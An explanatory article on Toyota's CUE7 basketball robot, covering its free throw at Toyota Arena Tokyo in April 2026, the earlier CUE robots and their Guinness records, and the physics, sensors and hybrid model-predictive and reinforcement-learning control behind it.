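# Toyota's CUE7 basketball robot and its free throw at Toyota Arena Tokyo

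## What happened at Toyota Arena Tokyo, and the robots that came before

CUE7 is a humanoid robot, about 2.19 m tall, that rolls on two wheels and can dribble and shoot a basketball. Toyota Motor Corporation developed it at its Frontier Research Center, which also works on robots for factories, hospitals and homes. It is the seventh model in the CUE series, which Toyota employees began as a volunteer project in 2017. The public first saw it on Sunday 12 April 2026 at Toyota Arena Tokyo, at halftime of a game between Alvark Tokyo and Shimane Susanoo Magic, two clubs in Japan's professional B.League. In front of about 8,400 people, the robot made a free throw and then missed a longer shot.

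### The halftime show

The robot performed at halftime, when clubs put on entertainment. For halftime of the previous day's game between the same two teams, Alvark had planned to premiere a 90-second cartoon about a small Godzilla, according to Have Good Holiday's *Alvark Tokyo's 2nd Collaboration with TV Anime "Chibi Godzilla Raids Again"*.

The fullest account of the robot's few minutes on court comes from a trade publication for the metalworking industry, in Seisanzai Japan's *Toyota unveils "CUE7," latest AI basketball robot in Guinness World Record-holding series* (2026). CUE7 appeared at centre court in a bright red shell, balancing on its two wheels. It moved across the court towards the audience and leaned into its turns as a runner does. Then it stopped and dribbled on the spot. For the free throw it lifted the ball from chest height and released it in one smooth motion, and the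 ball went in on the first attempt. It tried a three-pointer next, and that one bounced off the rim. (The magazine charitably counted the miss as one more human touch.)

Fox News, which gave the crowd figure, also reported that the robot began by standing up smoothly from a seated position. It mentioned the successful free throw but left out the missed three-pointer, giving the impression that CUE7 had made every shot that evening when it had made one of two. It also wrote that CUE7 did all this "without any human input", which leaves unclear who started the routine and how much of it the engineers had written beforehand. *Toyota's New Basketball Robot CUE7 Unveiled* (2026), from Toyota's in-house news outlet Toyota Times, confirmed the date and the arena and reported "thunderous applause".

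TechEBlog's *Toyota CUE7 Basketball Robot 2026* (2026) reports that the robot picked the ball up off the ground, which is also doubtful. Neither Toyota Times nor Seisanzai Japan mentions this. For a robot of that height balancing on two wheels, bending down to pick up a ball would have been one of the more impressive parts of the show, and Toyota would have had every reason to talk about it.

Alvark had begun the publicity two weeks earlier, on 26 March, when CUE7 signed a "player agreement" with the club, Seisanzai Japan reported. The club had made similar gestures before. Its website already listed CUE2 among the players in February 2019, with Toyota City as its home town, according to Toyota's *The Development Diary of CUE, the AI Basketball Robot* (2019). Later that year the club issued a press release sending CUE4 "on temporary transfer" to another team, Levanga Hokkaido. Toyota's accounts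 of these registrations describe shows and skills contests, but no robot playing in a league game. The club and the company are close. In 2019 Alvark had its offices on the twelfth floor of Toyota's Tokyo head office. CUE7 made its debut before a friendly crowd in the club's new home arena, which bears Toyota's name. The arena opened in October 2025, according to Robbins Sports Surfaces (2026), which supplied its court floor.

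### The distances on the court

The two shots of 12 April differed a good deal in difficulty, as the court's measurements show. The International Basketball Federation (FIBA)'s *Official Basketball Rules 2024* (2024), the edition in force that day, sets the rim 3.05 m above the floor, the free-throw line 5.80 m from the endline behind the basket, and the three-point line in an arc 6.75 m from the basket. The guide to court markings from DLGSC, the sport department of the state of Western Australia, gives the same distances for both lines.

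These two figures start from different places, which easily causes confusion. The 6.75 m runs from the point on the floor directly below the centre of the rim. The 5.80 m runs from the endline, and the basket hangs well inside the court: the face of the backboard is 1.20 m in from the endline, and the centre of the rim is about 0.375 m further in. That puts the rim's centre 1.575 m from the endline. A free throw therefore has to cover 5.80 − 1.575 = 4.225 m horizontally, or about 4.2 m. (The 4.6 m that people often quote is the distance to the backboard.)

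A three-pointer from the arc has to travel about 2.5 m, or 60 per cent, further than a free throw, and the extra distance magnifies any error in the throw. In 2019 Tomohiro Nomi, who leads the CUE team, said that CUE2 would miss a three-pointer if its shooting motion was off by a single degree, according to Toyota's diary.

### From a volunteer project to CUE6

The series began in the Toyota Engineering Society, a voluntary organisation of about 30,000 employees founded in 1947. The society held an event with the theme "Absolute beginners take up the challenge of developing AI from scratch", and the members who took part did not know how much they would have to study. One of them quoted Hanamichi Sakuragi, the hero of the basketball manga *Slam Dunk*, who asks whether 20,000 practice shots will be enough. According to Toyota, this led the group to the idea of a robot that would work out the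 distance to the basket by itself and never miss. In Toyota's later *Regarding the Frontier Research Center's Exhibition at World Robot Summit 2025 AICHI*, the conversation is instead about how much data an AI needs for training. The name CUE expressed a hope that the project would be a cue for colleagues to try something new.

None of the members had built a robot before. Their first one was 1.90 m tall, stood on a sturdy box and shot only from close range. At a public event held by the society, it made nine of ten shots. The project was supposed to end there, but Alvark Tokyo asked for a performance, and on 28 March 2018 the robot shot baskets at halftime of one of the club's games. The response persuaded Toyota's management to give the team two more years. According to the timeline in Toyota's *AI Basketball Robot CUE Achieves Second Guinness World Record* (2024), the volunteers began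 building basketball robots as part of their jobs on 1 May 2018.

CUE2 followed in November 2018 and stood on its own feet, without the box. At its debut it made two three-pointers in a row, then missed from further out. A week earlier it could not make even a free throw, and the team of nine kept adjusting it until the last moment.

CUE3 made the series famous with a shot at its debut on 10 April 2019. It scored from the centre line, about 12 m from the basket, after missing every such shot in rehearsal. Clips spread to American sports channels, and Guinness World Records contacted the team. Guinness had asked once before, in March 2018, but the team had declined because the first CUE needed three minutes to prepare between shots, too long for them to count as consecutive. This time the team changed the arm's follow-through so that CUE3 could get ready for the next shot immediately, and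 ran a trial of 200 free throws to see whether the motors would withstand the strain.

Toyota's second *Development Diary of CUE* (2019) describes the attempt, which took place on 17 May 2019 in Fuchu, in western Tokyo. Guinness's adjudicator set a minimum of five shots in a row. Once the robot had made five, the team could not start again, so a miss on the sixth would have left them with a record of five. They also could not alter the robot after the start. The adjudicator checked the ball pressure, the distance and the height of the basket, and found that dunks by Alvark's players had tilted the basket by two millimetres. CUE3 then shot about every 12 seconds for six hours and 35 minutes, making 2,020 free throws without a miss. The team chose to stop at that number during the attempt, partly for lack of time and partly in honour of the Tokyo 2020 Olympics.

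Guinness World Records lists CUE3's record as *Most consecutive basketball free throws by a humanoid robot (assisted)*, but press reports tend to drop the word "assisted". Senda describes the help in *Robotic member of Japanese basketball team sets free throws record*, an article for Guinness. Team members placed every ball on CUE3's hands and triggered every shot from a control desk, swapping roles every 50 throws. The robot did not have to find a ball, grasp it or decide when to throw.

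CUE3 had to repeat a throw from one spot more than two thousand times. This was harder than it sounds because the ball's path depends on how it sits in the hand and how it leaves it. Each throw also nudges the robot slightly out of position, and the current to the motors varies from shot to shot. The team told Toyota's diarist that half a year earlier, a badly adjusted CUE could miss 30 shots in a row. The human record is higher than CUE3's, at 5,221 consecutive free throws in 1996, according to Toyota Times' *Toyota's AI Basketball Robot CUE5* (2022).

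Reports on CUE7 have misstated this record in two ways. Carscoops (2026), a car news site, credited the 2,020 free throws to CUE7, which did not exist at the time. Seisanzai Japan, which is reliable on the halftime show, described the record as the most free throws "in one minute", which would have required about 34 shots a second.

CUE4, from November 2019, was designed to need less help than its predecessors. It could grasp a ball by itself and move around the court without trailing power and communication cables. In January 2020 it entered the three-point contest at the B.League's All-Star Game, where players have a minute to take five shots from each of five positions. Toyota's *The Development Diary of CUE, the AI Basketball Robot: Third story* reports that in rehearsal the day before, the robot could not grip the ball and did not score once. In the contest it scored 11 times. Toyota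 doesn't give the number of attempts or the time they took, so its shooting percentage can't be calculated.

CUE5 performed before games and at halftime during the Tokyo Olympics, which the pandemic had delayed to the summer of 2021. It shot from half court and dribbled, according to Toyota's *The Ever-Evolving AI Basketball Robot, CUE!* (2022). Dribbling was new. The left hand had been locked in position on earlier models, but CUE5's had extra joints that let it follow the ball, and cameras in the robot's feet tracked each bounce. Some foreign media treated one missed half-court shot as a shock, which suggests that CUE3 had earned a reputation for accuracy.

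Toyota unveiled CUE6 at halftime of an Alvark game on 24 December 2022, according to its *Show Evolution! AI Basketball Robot* (2023). Three weeks later the robot took part in the All-Star Game's Skills Challenge, a timed course of dribbling, passing and shooting. On 26 September 2024 in Nagakute, near Nagoya, it scored from 24.55 m and took the Guinness record for the farthest basketball shot by a humanoid robot. The engineers had aimed to throw from one goal to the other, according to Toyota's *CUE6 aims for a Guinness World Record(TM) with an ultra-long shot!*. The centres of the two rims on a 28 m FIBA court are 24.85 m apart. To reach that range, the engineers used a spring in the throwing arm and a computer search for better throwing motions.

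CUE6 made the shot on its second try, after the first ball hit the rim and came back towards the robot, Newman (2024) reports for Guinness in *Humanoid robot could be the future of basketball after sinking shot*. She adds that Joshua Walker made the longest shot by a human in 2022, from 34.6 m, after a great many attempts.

CUE3's Guinness record for free throws is strong evidence of repeatability, since a single miss would have ended the run. CUE6's Guinness record for a long shot shows that the robot had the power for the distance and could aim well enough to score at least once, but not how often it would score. The halftime shows and CUE7's free throw in April are even weaker evidence of reliability, since CUE2, CUE3 and CUE4 all failed badly in practice shortly before they succeeded in public.

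### Starting again with CUE7

Each model up to CUE6 built on the one before. For CUE7, Nomi told reporters, "we discarded everything we had built up and started again from scratch". Toyota Times calls this a "full model change", the term Japanese carmakers use for a new generation of a car rather than a facelift. Nomi described the new robot to Seisanzai Japan as "a first step toward creating a true basketball robot", whereas CUE6 specialized in shooting. The new body is lighter and has two wheels instead of four.

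"Everything" is an overstatement, though. Seisanzai Japan reports that CUE7 still uses model predictive control, a method from the earlier models, and pairs it with a newer one, reinforcement learning. CUE7 also seems to have lost some abilities for now because of the fresh start. Nomi said that it can so far dribble and shoot only while standing in place, and that the team would like to explore dribbling on the run and catching passes. CUE5 could apparently already dribble on the move, since Toyota Times gave a speed of 7 km/h for it. The magazine also rated CUE7's shooting as slightly less accurate than CUE6's.

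A robot like CUE7 is made of rigid parts connected by joints. At a motor-driven joint, an electric motor turns one part relative to the next, much as muscles bend the arm at the elbow, and a sensor measures the angle. CUE6 threw the ball by moving each joint through the right positions at the right times.

The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. It does this many times a second because a robot on two wheels starts to fall as soon as the corrections stop.

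Model predictive control is one way of choosing those commands. The software uses a mathematical model of how the robot moves to predict what different commands would lead to over the next moments. It picks the best series of commands, carries out only the first, then takes new readings and plans again. A driver does something similar by continually looking a few seconds down the road and adjusting the wheel. Engineers write the model and decide what counts as a good outcome, but the software works out the movements as it goes along and can respond when something pushes the robot off course. Fox News's description of engineers programming the robot's movements "step by step" is therefore misleading.

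In reinforcement learning, engineers write less of the solution. They define a reward, which is a score for good behaviour, and a program tries actions repeatedly until it finds the ones that score highest. In Toyota's *Work on Humanoid Robots and Reinforcement Learning*, Takahiro Ito and Mitsuki Morita, two engineers at the Frontier Research Center, give examples from a walking robot, a test platform separate from CUE7. Their program earned a bonus for walking close to a target speed and lost points whenever a foot slipped, but the engineers did not specify how the robot should place its feet.

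Such training produces a policy, a mathematical function that takes in what the robot senses and outputs what it should do next. The policy can do all or part of the controller's job while the robot is running. Engineers commonly finalize the policy before they put a robot to work, in which case the trial and error ends before an audience sees the robot.

Most of that trial and error takes place in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings that follows the laws of physics as closely as possible. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything, and many copies can practise at once. But real motors have friction and real cameras produce errors, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on the physical robot. Engineers call this difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

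## The body: two wheels, less weight, sensors and computer

CUE7 weighs 74 kg, compared with about 120 kg for CUE6. Toyota's Frontier Research Center gave both figures in a post on X, according to *Toyota Unveils Basketball-Shooting Robot With Vision Tech* (Ticong, 2026). For an exhibition in December 2025, Toyota listed a robot it called simply CUE as 211 cm tall, 123 kg and 61 cm across the shoulders, with a "shoe size" of 63 cm. Judging by the date and weight, this was probably CUE6. If so, CUE7 is about 8 cm taller and well over a third lighter.

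Fox News attributes the weight saving to a simpler structure and fewer "axles". That may be a mistranslation, since CUE7 has only two wheels and the Japanese word *jiku* means both "axle" and "axis". Robot engineers count motor-driven joints as axes, as Toyota's engineers do when they describe the "three axes of the right arm" on CUE6, meaning the shoulder, elbow and wrist. If so, CUE7 has fewer motor-driven joints than CUE6, and each joint left out saves the weight of a motor, its gears and its wiring.

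Seisanzai Japan reports that the motors are also smaller, which lets the robot run for longer, but gives no running time. A lighter forearm needs less force to swing, so the elbow can have a smaller motor, which leaves less weight for the shoulder to carry. Smaller motors also draw less current, and large currents had caused problems on CUE6. When the engineers raised the maximum to 100 amperes for the long-distance record, electrical noise from the motor's drive circuit got into the line from the joint's angle sensor, and the motor stopped in the middle of the throw.

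The smaller motors presumably cost CUE7 some throwing power, but a free throw takes far less of it than CUE6's record shot did.

### From four wheels to two

CUE6 had two wheels on each side. A robot on four wheels stays upright as long as its centre of mass, the point at which its whole weight balances, lies above the rectangle between the wheels. It doesn't need to correct its balance, so it would remain standing with the power off.

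CUE7 has one wheel on each foot, according to NDTV's *Toyota's New Machine On Wheels Can Compete Against NBA Star Stephen Curry*. Because the wheels are side by side, the rectangle of support shrinks to a line. The wheels support the robot on its left and right but not in front or behind, so it must constantly correct its balance. When the body starts to tip forward, the wheels roll forward to get back underneath it. Toyota calls the design an "inverted two-wheel structure", after the inverted pendulum, a weight balanced on top of its pivot like a broom on an open palm. Stuff (2026) compared the base to a foldable Segway, a two-wheeled scooter that balances the same way.

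Two wheels make a robot less stable when it stands still, though some reports present them as the safer arrangement. TechEBlog wrote of "a more secure footing", and NDTV of a lower risk of falling during fast movements. The claim makes sense only during turns, when a tall robot that can't lean may tip over sideways.

Four wheels help most during the shot. A basketball weighs about 0.6 kg and on a free throw moves forward at roughly 4.5 m/s as it leaves the hand. If the wheels turned freely, the recoil from the ball alone would roll a 74 kg robot backwards at nearly 4 cm/s and a 120 kg robot at a little over 2 cm/s. The swing of the arm, which is much heavier than the ball, also disturbs the body. A four-wheeled robot can brake its wheels so that friction with the floor resists the push. A two-wheeled robot can't simply lock its wheels, because it has to keep adjusting them to stay upright.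 It has to absorb the push by moving, just when its hand should be following an exact path.

Toyota accepted this disadvantage to gain mobility. According to Seisanzai Japan, CUE6 could not lean into turns, so it slowed down in corners. The magazine links CUE7's slightly lower shooting accuracy to the decision to prioritize movement.

### Leaning into a turn

A robot of mass *m* moving at speed *v* round a curve of radius *r* needs a force of *mv*²/*r* towards the centre of the curve. The floor supplies this force by pushing sideways on the tyres. Because the force acts far below the robot's centre of mass, it tends to push the wheels inwards from under the body and tip the robot outwards.

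Leaning inwards cancels this effect. The floor pushes up with a force equal to the robot's weight, *mg*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and it pushes sideways with *mv*²/*r*. If the body leans so that the centre of mass lies along the direction of the two pushes combined, they no longer tip it either way. The lean angle θ, measured from the vertical, then satisfies

tan θ = *v*² / (*rg*)

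The mass has dropped out, so a heavy robot and a light one need the same lean.

Toyota Times gave CUE5's speed as 7 km/h, or about 2 m/s. At that speed, on a curve with a radius of 1.5 m, tan θ = 4 / (1.5 × 9.81) = 0.27, so θ is about 15 degrees. Because speed is squared in the formula, it has a large effect on the angle. On the same curve, θ is 4 degrees at 1 m/s and more than 31 degrees at 3 m/s.

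A robot that stays upright tips over once *v*²/(*rg*) exceeds the ratio of half the distance between its left and right wheels to the height of its centre of mass. Toyota has not given either measurement for CUE6. If we assume plausible round numbers, with wheels 40 cm apart and a centre of mass 1 m above the floor, the limit is 0.2, and the robot would tip at about 1.7 m/s on the 1.5 m curve. In practice it would have to stay well below that speed. For a robot that leans, grip sets the limit. In the 2 m/s example, the tyres must withstand a sideways force of 0.27 times the robot's weight, which rubber on a clean, dry court should manage.

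A bicycle leans easily because its wheels are one behind the other, so it can tilt about the line where they touch the ground. When two wheels are side by side on a rigid axle, tilting the body sideways lifts one of them off the floor.

Putting each wheel on its own leg and making the legs different lengths solves the problem. A skier does this in a turn by bending the inside knee and stretching the outside leg. With the wheels again 40 cm apart, a lean of 15 degrees requires the inside leg to be about 11 cm shorter than the outside one (40 cm × 0.27). The wheels tilt with the legs, so they need rounded tyres like those of a motorcycle. Alternatively, the robot can keep its legs upright and bend sideways at the hips or waist. This shifts only the weight of the upper body, so the upper body must lean further than 15 degrees to have the same effect.

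Toyota has not disclosed which of these methods CUE7 uses, if either. NDTV reports that the robot has a wheel on each foot, which suggests separate legs. Fox News reports that it rose from a seated position in April, so its legs must bend. Both details fit the skier's method, but they don't prove that the two legs can bend by different amounts at speed.

### How the robot measures distance

To balance, a robot needs sensors that track its own body. On the separate test platform that Toyota's engineers used for walking and dribbling, encoders measured the angle of each joint, and an inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration, tracked the body's tilt and movement. CUE7 must have something equivalent, although the published descriptions mostly cover its outward-facing sensors.

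CUE7 has a stereo camera in its head and a lidar sensor in its torso. Reports differ on what each does. Fox News reports that the lidar detects the surroundings and the camera works out the distance and angle for the shot. NDTV and TechEBlog report that the camera finds the hoop and the lidar measures the precise distance. Either arrangement could work, and a robot can also combine the two measurements.

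A stereo camera measures distance much as a pair of eyes does. It has two lenses a fixed distance apart, and a nearby object appears in slightly different places in the two pictures. Software finds the same point, such as the front of the rim, in both pictures and measures the shift between them in pixels. The distance is then

*Z* = *fB* / *d*

where *B* is the spacing of the lenses, *f* is the focal length expressed in pixels, and *d* is the shift. Toyota has not published these values for CUE7. For a camera with lenses 12 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a rim 4.2 m away, the free-throw distance, produces a shift of about 29 pixels.

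An error of one pixel in that shift changes the estimated distance by about 15 cm. The uncertainty grows with the square of the distance, so the same one-pixel error produces an error of about 40 cm at the three-point distance of 6.75 m and less than 1 cm for a ball 1 m away. Good software can match points to a fraction of a pixel, which reduces all three errors in proportion, but a stereo camera still measures the distance to a nearby ball more precisely than the distance to a faraway basket.

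Lidar measures distance with laser light. The common type sends a short pulse and times the reflection's return. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. A pulse reflected from 4.2 m away returns after about 28 billionths of a second, and the electronics must time it to within about 0.07 billionths to measure the distance to the nearest centimetre. The timing error hardly depends on the distance, which gives lidar an advantage for distant targets.

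A basketball rim is a thin metal ring, so a lidar with widely spaced beams may detect it only occasionally. The backboard is much larger, but it is usually glass, which lets much of the lidar's light through. A camera is therefore useful as well, because it can recognise the rim by its shape and colour while the lidar measures larger objects around the court.

Neither account explains how CUE7 tracks the ball near the floor. CUE5 used cameras in its feet to track the ball while dribbling, and Ticong reports that CUE6 had foot-mounted cameras too. Toyota's test platform used a camera on its head instead. If CUE7 works like the test platform, its head camera has to point steeply down at the ball during the dribble and then slightly up at the rim for the shot.

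### Hands and batteries

To shoot, the hands must hold the ball in the same position each time and release it cleanly. To dribble, they must push the ball down and then give way as it comes back up. CUE4 was the first in the series with a human-like hand, according to Toyota UK's *CUE 4, Toyota’s new sporting hero* (2020).

Stuff describes CUE7's hands as able to "cup, catch, and dribble the ball". "Catch" almost certainly means only collecting the ball from the robot's own bounce, since Nomi listed catching passes as something the team still wants to develop. Seisanzai Japan singled out the wrist's movement during the dribble as strikingly human. A flexing wrist can keep the hand on the ball longer, which gives the robot more time to steer it.

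CUE7's batteries came from Toyota's racing technology, according to Fox News, which doesn't name the racing programme or the type of cell. TechEBlog called them "high-torque batteries from race cars", but torque is a motor's twisting force, which batteries don't have. A racing battery can deliver a lot of energy in a short time without overheating or weighing much. That would suit a robot that mostly makes small corrections but needs a burst of current to stand up or throw. How long it can run on a charge depends on the total energy stored, and here CUE7's smaller motors help more than a racing battery would. The racing connection is plausible given Toyota's history in motorsport, but it comes only from these two reports.

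### The onboard computer

On 6 October 2026, the electronics trading company Ryosan Ryoyo (リョーサン菱洋, 2026) announced that it had provided Toyota with a Jetson AGX Orin Industrial module for CUE7, along with two products from the hardware maker Connect Tech, the AGX202 and JCB002. The Jetson, made by the American chip company NVIDIA, is a compact computer for robots and other machines. It combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, which performs many simple calculations at once and so suits the neural networks that identify objects in images.

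Toyota wanted an onboard computer that could run Toyota's own recognition and control software quickly, so that CUE7 could respond to its surroundings and the ball's irregular movement while dribbling. Ryosan Ryoyo writes that Toyota chose the products because they were small and light and could recognise the ball and surroundings accurately in real time. Ryosan Ryoyo was advertising products it sells, and it gave no measurements of speed or accuracy. It also didn't say when the computer was installed, so the robot that played in April may have had a different one.

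Without an onboard computer, the robot would have to send its camera pictures by radio to a larger machine beside the court and wait for the result. Two full-HD cameras taking 60 pictures a second produce about 750 megabytes of raw data every second, more than an ordinary wireless link can carry. Compressing the pictures would make them fit but takes time. Thousands of phones in an arena can also make a radio signal unreliable.

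A ball that falls 1 m reaches about 4.4 m/s. In a delay of 50 milliseconds it would travel another 22 cm, nearly its own width, and the hand would arrive where the ball used to be. Toyota's engineers found on their test platform that such delays, together with errors in recognising the ball, often spoiled dribbling that had worked in simulation. An onboard computer avoids the delay of sending data across the arena and back, though the camera still needs time to take a picture and the software needs time to analyse it. If a two-wheeled robot also relied on the radio link for balance, an interruption could make it fall.

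### Conflicting weights and an unconfirmed price

In August 2026, *Toyota создала уникального робота, который может играть в баскетбол* (За рулем, 2026), a news item in a Russian car magazine, reported a different weight for CUE7, 78 kg, along with an aluminium frame and about thirty electric motors. A few days later, *Parece Pau Gasol, pero es un robot* (Beas, 2026), in the Spanish sports paper Estadio Deportivo, also put the weight at 78 kg.

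The 74 kg figure is better sourced, since it comes from the Frontier Research Center's own post, and Seisanzai Japan still gave it in June. За рулем cites Auto Mail, a Russian car site, rather than Toyota. Its summary line also credits CUE7 with the 24.5-metre shot, which CUE6 made. The robot may have gained 4 kg over the summer from a new battery or other equipment, or someone may have weighed it with different parts attached. 74 kg is the figure to use until Toyota gives a new one.

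The figure of thirty motors is harder to check because there is no official number to compare it with. Thirty is reasonable for a humanoid with two arms, two legs and working hands. It is also the number Toyota gave in December 2025 for Tommy, a 90 cm talking robot modelled on a Toyota Times presenter and shown at the same exhibition as CUE. The figure could have been taken from Tommy by mistake, but there is no evidence that it was.

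NDTV gives CUE7's height as 219 cm, and Carscoops gives it as 2.18 m. Both round to 7 feet 2 inches, which converts back to 218 cm, so the 1 cm difference probably comes from that conversion.

Carscoops wrote that CUE7 "is estimated to cost around $150,000", without saying who made the estimate. The car site AUTOUA attributed the same sum to unnamed "Japanese media", and Humanoid.Guide's *CUE7*, a page in an online directory of robots, gives it under the label "Not Verified". None of the three attributes the figure to Toyota or to anyone who has seen the bills, and they may all have copied it from the same place. It isn't clear whether the figure means the cost of the parts, the cost of building one robot or a hypothetical selling price. Toyota has announced no commercial version, so there is no list price to check it against.

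## How planning and learned behaviour are combined

While CUE7 rolls, dribbles or shoots, its controller also has to stop it from falling over. Engineers study this problem with a simplified robot: a single heavy point on top of a weightless rod, with a wheel at the bottom. For small leans forwards or backwards, its motion follows the equation

θ'' = (*g*/*l*)θ − *a*/*l*

Here θ is the angle between the rod and the vertical, in radians, and θ'' is the angular acceleration, the rate at which the tipping speed changes. The distance from the wheel's axle to the centre of mass is *l*. The wheel's acceleration along the floor is *a*, which is positive in the direction of the lean, and *g* is again 9.81 m/s².

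The first term is the effect of gravity. It grows with the lean, so a robot that has begun to tip tips faster and faster. The second term is the effect of the wheel, which can drive back under the robot's weight.

Suppose that *l* is 1 m, the robot is at rest with a lean of 1 degree, and the wheel does nothing. The lean after *t* seconds is then

θ(*t*) = θ₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*l*))

where θ₀ is the starting lean and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, a function that soon grows exponentially. After half a second the lean is 2.5 degrees, which a spectator might not notice. After one second it is about 11.5 degrees, and from there it doubles roughly every 0.22 seconds. A real body has its mass spread out, so it tips somewhat more slowly, but in the same way.

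To stop the fall, the wheel has to accelerate in the direction of the lean. At *a* = *g*θ, which is only 0.17 m/s² for a lean of 1 degree, the two terms cancel. Anything more brings the body back up. At twice that acceleration the body is upright again after about 0.4 seconds, but by then it is swinging the other way at more than 5 degrees per second, so the wheel must ease off before the body gets there. A simple controller does this with the rule

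*a* = *k*θ + *c*θ'

where θ' is the tipping speed and *k* and *c* are numbers that the engineers choose. If *k* is larger than *g*, the first part acts like a spring that pulls the body upright. The second part acts like a shock absorber that stops it from overshooting.

Standing up from a seat, as Fox News reported CUE7 doing in April, is harder. The seat carries part of the robot's weight, and the centre of mass usually lies behind the wheels. To get up, the robot has to bring its centre of mass over the axle, either by leaning forwards or by rolling the wheels back, and it loses the seat's support as it rises. Its centre of mass is also low at that point, which makes it fall faster. With *l* at 0.5 m, the lean doubles about every 0.16 seconds. As the legs straighten, *l* grows, and the same wheel acceleration has less effect on the lean. The robot has to keep its balance through these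 changes while the leg motors push its body about.

### Model predictive control

A fixed rule like the one above responds only to the present lean and tipping speed, but a two-wheeled robot often needs to act earlier. To drive forwards, for example, it first has to roll backwards a little. It can accelerate forwards only while it leans forwards, and if it is upright and can't bend at the waist, it has to pull its wheels back to start the lean. If the wheels drove straight towards the goal, the robot would tip over backwards.

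The motors also limit how far the robot can lean and still recover. If the wheels can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², a robot with *l* = 1 m can recover from a lean of up to about 17 degrees, provided that it isn't already tipping. If it is tipping, the lean plus the tipping speed divided by √(*g*/*l*), which is 3.13 here, must stay below the same 17 degrees. For a robot that leans only 10 degrees but is tipping at 30 degrees per second, the total is 10 + 30/3.13, or nearly 20 degrees, so the wheels can no longer stop it from falling.

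Model predictive control (MPC) deals with both difficulties by working out the consequences of its commands in advance. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, set out the general problem. In slightly simplified notation, the controller chooses the commands *u*₀, *u*₁, … *u*ₙ₋₁ that

minimise *V*(*x*ₙ) + Σ *ℓ*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), summed from *k* = 0 to *n* − 1

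subject to

*x*₀ = *s*

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ)

*h*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ≥ 0

The state *s* is a list of numbers that describes the robot at this moment. For the simplified robot, these are the lean, the tipping speed, the position on the floor and the rolling speed. The first condition requires the plan to start from the robot's current state. The function *f* is the model, which takes a state and a command and gives the state a moment later. Here it would be the pendulum equation, divided into short time steps. The third condition sets the limits, such as the maximum wheel acceleration of 3 m/s².

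The cost *ℓ* measures how bad each step of the plan is. If the robot should roll at 1 m/s, stay fairly upright and treat its motors gently, the engineers might write

*ℓ* = 10θ² + (*v* − 1)² + 0.1*a*²

where *v* is the rolling speed. The weights 10, 1 and 0.1 are made up for this example, and changing them changes how the robot moves. With a higher weight on θ², it would lean less and take longer to reach its speed. *V* is an estimate of all the cost that comes after the end of the plan. Without it, a short plan might end with the robot at exactly the right speed and about to fall on its face.

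With steps of 0.02 seconds and *n* = 50, the plan covers one second. The controller reads the sensors, searches for the best series of 50 commands within the limits, sends the first one to the motors and discards the other 49. At the next reading, 0.02 seconds later, the robot is never quite where the model predicted, so the controller plans again from the robot's actual state.

This calculation produces the backward roll at the start without anyone having programmed it. Every series of commands without the roll leads to a fall or a slow start, and so scores worse.

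All this has to happen fast. *Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that planned 100 times a second for the MIT Humanoid, a walking robot that weighs about 25 kg. Each plan covered 12 steps and included the robot's posture, its speed and the forces under its feet. To finish in a hundredth of a second, the computer improved a rough first guess once instead of looking for the exact optimum. A longer plan or a more detailed model would have taken more time.

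MPC depends on the accuracy of its model. In simulation, the MIT controller on its own failed almost immediately on uneven ground because its model put the floor at the wrong height. The search also returns nothing if no plan satisfies all the limits. Reiter and colleagues write that engineers often avoid this by allowing a plan to break a limit but penalising it heavily.

### Why "step by step" is wrong

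Under model predictive control (MPC), the controller computes new movements while the robot is operating. Fox News's description of engineers programming the movements "step by step" would fit a machine that repeats a fixed sequence.

The description fits CUE6's record throw better. According to Toyota, four numbers determined each joint's whole motion, so the movement was set before the arm began to swing. Even for that throw, a computer search chose the numbers.

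Fox News also wrote that every new motion needed new programming, which is partly true. To dribble under MPC, a robot needs a model that includes the ball, a cost function that describes good dribbling, and new limits for the hand. Creating these takes a lot of work, but it is different from writing out the movements. The article is wrong that CUE7 uses reinforcement learning "instead" of MPC, since its next paragraph describes a hybrid of the two.

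### What a trained policy computes

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a similar aim. In the standard form that Jeon and colleagues use, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

*J*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *u*ₜ)], summed over all future steps *t*

Here *r* is the reward for giving command *u*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. E is the expected value, the average over many attempts, which vary because, for example, the robot starts in different positions or gets pushed at different moments. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward three seconds away for about 22 per cent.

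Reiter and colleagues treat MPC and RL as two approximate ways of solving the same problem. The cost that MPC minimises is the reward that RL maximises, with the sign reversed. MPC does most of its computing while the robot is moving, searching for good commands, whereas RL does most of its searching beforehand.

*Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such policy, for a walking humanoid called Themis. Fifty times a second, the policy takes in 98 numbers: how fast the body is rotating, which way is down, the angle and speed of each of 29 joints, the previous command, the walking speed that the operator wants, and a clock signal that times the steps. A neural network with three hidden layers turns these into 29 target angles, one for each joint. Each pass takes about 220,000 multiplications,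 a trivial amount for a modern computer.

A simpler controller at each joint then works out the torque for the motor:

torque = *K*ₚ × (target angle − actual angle) − *K*_d × joint speed

This is the spring and shock absorber again, with *K*ₚ as the stiffness of the spring and *K*_d as the strength of the damping.

The policy does not plan or compare alternatives, which makes it fast. If it moves a foot in time to catch a fall, that is because similar commands after similar readings led to high rewards in training. It can also cope with things that are hard to model, such as a foot landing slightly too early, if they came up often enough in training. But nobody can tell from 220,000 multiplications why it gave a certain command, or be sure what it will do in a situation unlike any it trained on.

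### The division of labour in CUE7

According to Ticong, Toyota's Frontier Research Center said on X that CUE7's controller is a hybrid of reinforcement learning (RL) and model predictive control (MPC). Seisanzai Japan reports that MPC plans the basic movement paths, while RL handles complex operations such as adjusting the robot's balance. The magazine says Toyota combines the two because RL may produce unstable movements and unexpected behaviour.

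The magazine gives this division as an example, so it may not be the whole arrangement. "Movement paths" could mean the robot's route across the court, the paths of its arms and body, or both.

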